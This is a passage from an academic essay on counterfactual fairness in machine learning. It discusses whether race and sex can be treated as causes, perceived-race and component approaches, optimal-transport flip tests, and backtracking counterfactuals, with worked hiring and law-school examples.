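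The objection is strongest against attempts to isolate a direct effect of sex for a whole group. If women and men applied to mathematics departments at equal rates, mathematics would no longer be a male subject, and being a woman would mean something different. The objection is weaker for a single applicant, because one more woman studying mathematics leaves the social pattern in place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are conceivable, but deny that these changes separate the category from its constituents. They propose diagrams of constitutive relations instead, but do not work out how an auditor would use one to test a classifier.

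Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow someone's race to change while the rest of the person stays fixed. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is socially constructed from ancestry, appearance and relations of power, it arguably can't vary separately from them. That leaves the view of race as an inherent biological trait, which they consider scientifically outdated.

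Being socially constructed does not make something unchangeable. Money is a social construction too, yet it is clear what it means to give someone more of it. Race is harder because no change to it is equally clear. Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that people can disagree about which counterfactual world is most similar to ours. Optimal transport at least makes this choice explicit in its cost function, though the choice may still be bad.

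### Perceptions, components and signals

One reply is to study perceived race instead of race itself. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) argue that this makes both the intervention and its timing clear. Kusner and colleagues suggested something similar, but Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that we still need to say what race is before we can say what people perceive.

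Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. Earlier discrimination may have kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, and the present employer's perception of the applicant's race cannot explain that.

The proposal also doesn't help transport methods. A lender first perceives an applicant's race after the applicant has acquired an education and a salary, so these features should stay fixed, and the right comparison is between two applicants with the same record but different apparent races. This comparison tests for direct discrimination. Black and colleagues designed the flip test to catch classifiers that ignore the recorded group but use features correlated with it, and this comparison misses them.

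Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into components, some of which can change. They recommend two kinds of study. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, and the other estimates the effect of a single component from differences within a racial group, for example by comparing Black applicants from different neighbourhoods. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, endorses an earlier version of the idea but suspects that the conditions under which people encounter race change, rather than race itself.

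An auditor could transport features between neighbourhoods instead of races. That makes the intervention clearer but the root-node assumption less plausible, because income and family background affect where people live.

Weinberger defends experiments such as the one in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names and found that the names affected who received a call back. The experimenters changed only the name, but the result is evidence of racial discrimination because employers treat the name as a signal of race. This argument is compatible with race being a social construction, and it does not require saying what an applicant's life would have been like as a member of another race. It is the most convincing of these replies, but it applies mainly where a decision-maker detects race, and Weinberger acknowledges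 that much discrimination works differently.

### Group differences without an effect of race

Another option is to withhold judgement about whether race is a cause. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues that this is reasonable because research on race often violates the conditions for inferring a cause.

In their 2026 work on mediation, Fernandes Machado and colleagues also avoid claiming that race is a cause. They draw race without incoming arrows by convention, which means only that they don't model what influences it. Sequential transport can still describe how group differences run along the assumed pathways, without identifying an effect of race.

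A causal reading would require much more. Group membership would have to be random, at least among people with the same measured background. No hidden factors could affect both the mediators and the outcome, and the attribute could not influence any confounder of that relationship.

The COMPAS analysis attributes most of the gap in reoffending to mediators such as prior offences. On the distributional reading, this means that most of the gap in estimated risk disappears when the calculation gives non-white defendants the mediator values of their white counterparts. A policy that reduced the difference in prior offences would not necessarily reduce reoffending by the same amount.

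Transport methods still have several uses under this reading. An auditor can run the flip test to find people whom a classifier treats differently from their matches, and then investigate why. A developer can use transport to equalise predictions across groups and can check the result directly. An analyst can describe which features account for a disparity, as economists do when they decompose wage gaps.

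But a lender could not tell the woman with 13 years of education and a salary of 38 that she would have had 15 years and a salary of 46 as a man, and a court could not use the difference to calculate damages. Even the descriptive results for individuals depend on the order of the mediators, as in the hiring example where one woman had three counterparts. Fernandes Machado and colleagues state the limits clearly but still use words such as "counterfactual" and "treatment", which readers may easily take as causal.

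### Changing background conditions instead of the group

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep the causal model but ask what could have led to a different decision for a person, given their actual race or sex, instead of what that person would have been like in another group. They use the backtracking counterfactuals introduced earlier, which alter the background conditions instead of the equations.

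In one example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but hires minority applicants only if they are qualified. Suppose applicants are qualified if they score at least 0, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A minority applicant who scores −1 is rejected, while her transported counterpart in the majority also scores −1 and is hired. The backtracking question is which scores would have got her the job as a member of the minority.

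The simplest version redraws whatever a person could change from the population's distribution and keeps the draws that lead to the other decision. For minority applicants, the scores that lead to an offer average about 0.80. For majority applicants, every score leads to an offer, so the average is 0. Bynum and colleagues describe this as unequal opportunity. Let Z be the features that represent opportunity, and mark values under the new background conditions with an asterisk. Their criterion for groups g and g′ is

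P(Z* | Ŷ* = y, G = g) = P(Z* | Ŷ* = y, G = g′) for every decision y.

They also measure the effort a person would need to get a different decision, as the distance between the person's current features and features that would lead to that decision. If the distance is the average difference in scores, the rejected applicant's effort is 1.80.

The method requires a causal model and a judgement about what people can change, but it does not have to assume modularity or that race is a cause, because nobody intervenes on race.

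Sometimes, too, no change to the predictor can meet the criterion. Bynum and colleagues simulated hiring data in which age-related circumstances affected one qualification. No model met the individual version of their criterion. Even random decisions would have failed, because people hired at random from each group have the same distribution of qualifications as their group, and these distributions already differ. On a sample of 5,000 law students, none of four predictors met the criterion when the entrance exam counted as part of opportunity, not even one that was counterfactually fair in the usual sense.

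Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing the process that created the imbalance. That may be right, but it does little to help a developer who has to choose a predictor now. In the simulation, removing the unbalanced qualification from the opportunity features made the criterion easy to satisfy. Choosing the opportunity features is much like choosing which mediators' group differences to accept as fair.

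The transport method of Liu and colleagues makes the smallest change to the background conditions that produces the other decision, instead of redrawing them.

This raises the rejected applicant's score from −1 to 0, an effort of 1 instead of 1.80. The analyst has to specify that she stays in the minority, since otherwise the smallest change might be to her group. The answer also depends on how the analyst measures distance between background conditions. Liu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data. The method requires a fully known causal model, so analysts who turned to transport because they didn't know the equations can't use it.
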